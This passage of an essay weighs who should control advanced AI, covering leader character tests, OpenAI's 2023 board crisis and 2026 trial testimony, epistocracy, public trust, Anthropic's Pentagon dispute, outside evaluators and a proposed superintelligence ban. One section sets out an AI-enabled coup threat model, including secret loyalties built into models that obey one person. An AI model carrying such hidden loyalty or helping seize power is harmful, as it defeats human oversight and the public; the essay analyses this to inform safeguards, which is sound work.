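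Even a weak correlation can matter at the very top, though. If the correlation is 0.1 and both traits follow a bell curve, the most psychopathic 1% of the population would make up about 1.9% of the top hundredth of leaders and about 3.3% of the top millionth. Nobody has shown that the correlation holds at that level, since there are too few presidents and heads of AI companies to study.

Narcissism has a similar pattern. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were neither better nor worse at leading. A review of 163 samples, described by Dolan (2025) in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, found that Machiavellian people, who expect the worst of others and deceive and exploit them, are no less likely than anyone else to be in charge. In the same review, a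 leader's Machiavellianism explained nearly half the variation in how followers rated their relationship with the leader, a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude. This link is far stronger than the link between any integrity test and conduct, but it is probably inflated, because an employee who dislikes a boss may rate him badly on everything.

According to one of the reviewers, peers and superiors tend not to notice how vicious the worst leaders are, but subordinates do. So a board choosing a chief executive should ask people who have worked under each candidate, and guarantee them anonymity. It should also watch for a double standard, since Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic tendencies went with slightly better ratings of effectiveness in men and worse ones in women.

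A character test makes more sense for leaders than for laboratory staff. If 3.3% of candidates for a top post were dangerous, and the test worked as well as the polygraph in the example of ten spies, about 15% of those who failed would be dangerous. In that example, 0.5% of the employees who failed were spies. Wrongly refusing a candidate also does less damage, because several other people could usually do the job. The experiments on power suggest that even honest leaders get worse in office, so somebody would have to repeat the test.

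But a determined candidate could fool any existing test of this kind. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures that resist manipulation. If the researchers succeed, whoever runs the test will have a say in who rules. A government could abuse such a power, as the Soviet Union did when its psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals.

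### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". This was a complaint about character, and the board had the legal power to act on it. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors.

Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (2026). It also reports that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, has since said the company would probably have fallen apart without him. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

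The board had given the staff almost no evidence for its complaint, so they could not tell whether it was fair. The staff also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. In March 2024 a law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

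More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, took the company to court, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had spent about a year gathering the evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

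Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. A gatekeeper should care whether someone lies about a safety review, because other people rely on the review to prevent harm.

Altman denied being dishonest. According to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always seemed honest with him, and the chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been open about his conflicts of interest. The court did not decide who was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed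 his claims.

Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for damaging witnesses, and Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. But both had supported Altman's return in 2023, so their testimony is harder to dismiss as spite. On balance, the trial made the board's complaint look better founded than it had at the time.

The board may well have judged Altman correctly, but it could not enforce its decision. It might have done better with a written standard of candour, evidence it was ready to show the staff, and a successor they would accept. An outside regulator has an advantage because a company's employees cannot threaten to leave it. In 2023 Britain's financial regulator banned Jes Staley, a former head of Barclays bank, from senior posts in finance for approving a letter that misled it about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.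 The regulator had to prove only that Staley had approved a particular misleading letter, not that he was a bad man.

### Whether knowing better gives anyone the right to rule

If the present leaders are unfit, one might want to give control to people who are better qualified. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by those judged to know best. His argument runs roughly like this:

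1. A defendant has a right to a competent jury. If the jurors ignored the evidence or acted out of spite, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict.
2. Voters, like jurors, make decisions that governments impose on other people by force.
3. Most voters know little about politics, and many who do follow it are as biased as football fans.
4. So people have a right not to live under an incompetent electorate's decisions.
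5. So if a system that gave more power to informed people worked better, we should adopt it.

Such a system might require voters to pass an examination or let a council of experts veto bad laws. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people in 1861. Applied to AI, the argument would favour giving control to a board of engineers and scientists rather than to a parliament whose members have never trained a model.

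Another philosopher, David Estlund, had already criticised this kind of argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them the right to command. He asks the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat, but she cannot order the patient to eat it. Estlund thinks a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

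Brennan replies that he doesn't need to show that experts are entitled to rule, only that incompetent people are not. Removing a drunk juror does not imply that the other eleven are superior to anyone. The reply works for a single juror because everyone can see that he is drunk. But if an exam removes half the electorate, the other half governs them, and someone still has to explain why those who failed should accept that.

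Estlund also argues that an educated electorate may have hidden biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good. Giving extra weight to the votes of educated women or educated poor people might not solve this, because the bias might come from something nobody has thought to measure. AI engineers could have the same problem. They know more about the technology than almost anyone, but many own shares in the companies that make it, and the people who feared it most may never have joined the industry. They could sincerely agree that a model is safe enough to sell and be wrong.

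Brennan proposes measuring the bias and correcting for it. Researchers can ask people about their income, sex, race and opinions, test their political knowledge, and estimate what the same public would want if everyone were well informed. This is ingenious, but it corrects only for the characteristics in the survey, and the people in charge of the test could abuse it, as Mississippi's registrars did when they used a test of constitutional understanding to keep Black citizens from voting.

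When applied to the people who would control AI, Estlund's first objection seems stronger than his second, because it holds even if they are unbiased. Experts should examine models and publish what they find, and a government that ignores them is foolish. But this doesn't give experts the authority to decide what risks everyone else must accept.

### Whom the public trusts

One possible way to decide who should control the technology is to ask whom the public trusts. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 30,000 adults in 25 countries. A median of 53% across those countries trusted the European Union to regulate the use of AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults that May, 31% said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years before.

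These numbers do not show that the EU is fitter than the United States to control AI, or that businesses had become more responsible. Most of the people Pew asked had probably never read an AI law. A few months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. Many of them were presumably judging the party in power. Reputation can also mislead people who look closely, as Wang Mang's did.

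Trust still matters to authority. If Estlund is right that rulers need a justification others can accept, a company that two-thirds of the public distrusts can hardly claim that people have agreed to its control, however competent it is.

### Leaving control with the companies

Companies know their own models best, and they can refuse a dangerous use before any law forbids it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how effective such a refusal is.

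In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

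On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Both did so on social media without citing any legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026).

The department then relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful because it punished the company for its public statements about safe uses of Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence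 its own models was part of the danger. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters choose the president, and Congress decides what the armed forces may lawfully do, but nobody elected Anthropic. A general who relies on a supplier's software in a war needs to know that the supplier will not change the software out of disapproval. By Estlund's reasoning, understanding the risks of autonomous weapons better than the Pentagon did would not entitle Anthropic to set defence policy.

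But a company can refuse to help the government without ruling over it. Anthropic's terms did not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model. The government could have just ended the contract, but it went much further and punished the company. The phrase "all lawful purposes" also leaves open who checks that an order is lawful, which was Hering's question.

A company's refusal is a weak safeguard because a competitor may accept the terms it rejected. The refusal also depends on who runs the company. The next chief executive might agree to any terms, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a board may be unable to remove a chief executive it distrusts.

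### Leaving control with governments

A government can bind every company in its country, including those that would have accepted worse terms. Citizens can vote it out, and courts can sometimes overrule it, as the judge in San Francisco did. None of this guarantees good judgement, as the American government's order of June 2026 showed.

A much graver danger is that a government with control of powerful AI might stop needing its citizens. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out an argument that runs roughly like this:

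1. Nobody can seize or keep power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people sometimes refuse, and the fear that they will refuse deters many coups.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it obey one person.
5. So a leader could seize power with very few human supporters.

The second step has good historical support. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite unit declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

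Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officers, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them go along is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all go along is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Unlike in the anthrax laboratory, involving more people makes everyone safer here, because the leader needs them all. Real officers watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent and the 1 in 38,000 figure is too low, but replacing officers with AI still clearly makes a coup more likely to succeed.

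Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them rather than to the law. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to a model that is far better than any other at planning, persuasion or hacking. The head of an AI company could use the last two methods as easily as a president could, so moving control from companies to governments does not remove the threat.

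The third and fourth steps are forecasts. No army can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines, and a coup also has to survive the public's reaction. Still, a rule against secret loyalties would not burden honest leaders, and it would be hard to introduce after a dishonest leader had taken power.

### Dividing control and letting outsiders inspect

Hume and Madison would have started by dividing power. Davidson and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no single group has a monopoly on them. This arrangement doesn't depend on any one leader being good, which is a great advantage when nobody can reliably measure leaders' characters.

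AI companies have begun to give outside inspectors access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

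Giving outside inspectors the same access as employees is better than taking a company's word. Murati said that a chief executive misreported what the lawyers had said about a safety review. An inspector with that access could have asked the lawyers. Outside inspectors also have less reason than staff to protect the share price.

Bank supervision can fail, so the comparison with banks offers limited reassurance. American examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, between 2004 and 2008. Their agency, which got more than a tenth of its income from the bank's fees, did little to make the bank change, and it collapsed. Those examiners had legal authority, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation, and neither company has announced that the evaluators may stop a release.

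A law could correct this by giving inspectors a right to enter and letting a public body halt a release based on what they find. The body would need published criteria and a quick appeal process, or it could abuse the power as easily as the officials did in June. Dividing control also slows decisions, which is a serious problem in an emergency. As with nuclear weapons, the exception should be narrow. An official might be allowed to shut down a dangerous model alone, but should need other people's agreement to release one or use it against someone.

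This seems the best of the arrangements that allow development to continue, because it is the only one that still works if one of the people in charge turns out to be bad. It fails if they are all bad or have all come to want the same thing.

### Giving it to nobody for now

Some people would rather the most powerful AI systems were never built, in which case nobody would control them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

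The argument is that if no company, government or committee is fit to hold a power, and a mistake with it could be permanent, people should not create that power until one of them is fit to hold it. Kant's objection to making people wait is no stronger here than it was with anthrax, but he would still ask how anyone could tell when the wait was over. People could at least meet the conditions of scientific agreement and public support, although a determined minority could keep disputing whether they had.

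A ban would prevent whatever good the systems would have done in the meantime. It would also leave existing models with the companies and governments that have them.

A ban would also be difficult to enforce. The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons in 1975, and four years later the leak at Sverdlovsk came from a plant that was making them. The treaty had no inspectors. A ban on AI might be easier to check, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are easier to find than a few flasks. But the inspectors would need the right to enter other countries' data centres and the means to punish those who cheated. That would give them a great deal of power, so other people would need a way to inspect them too.
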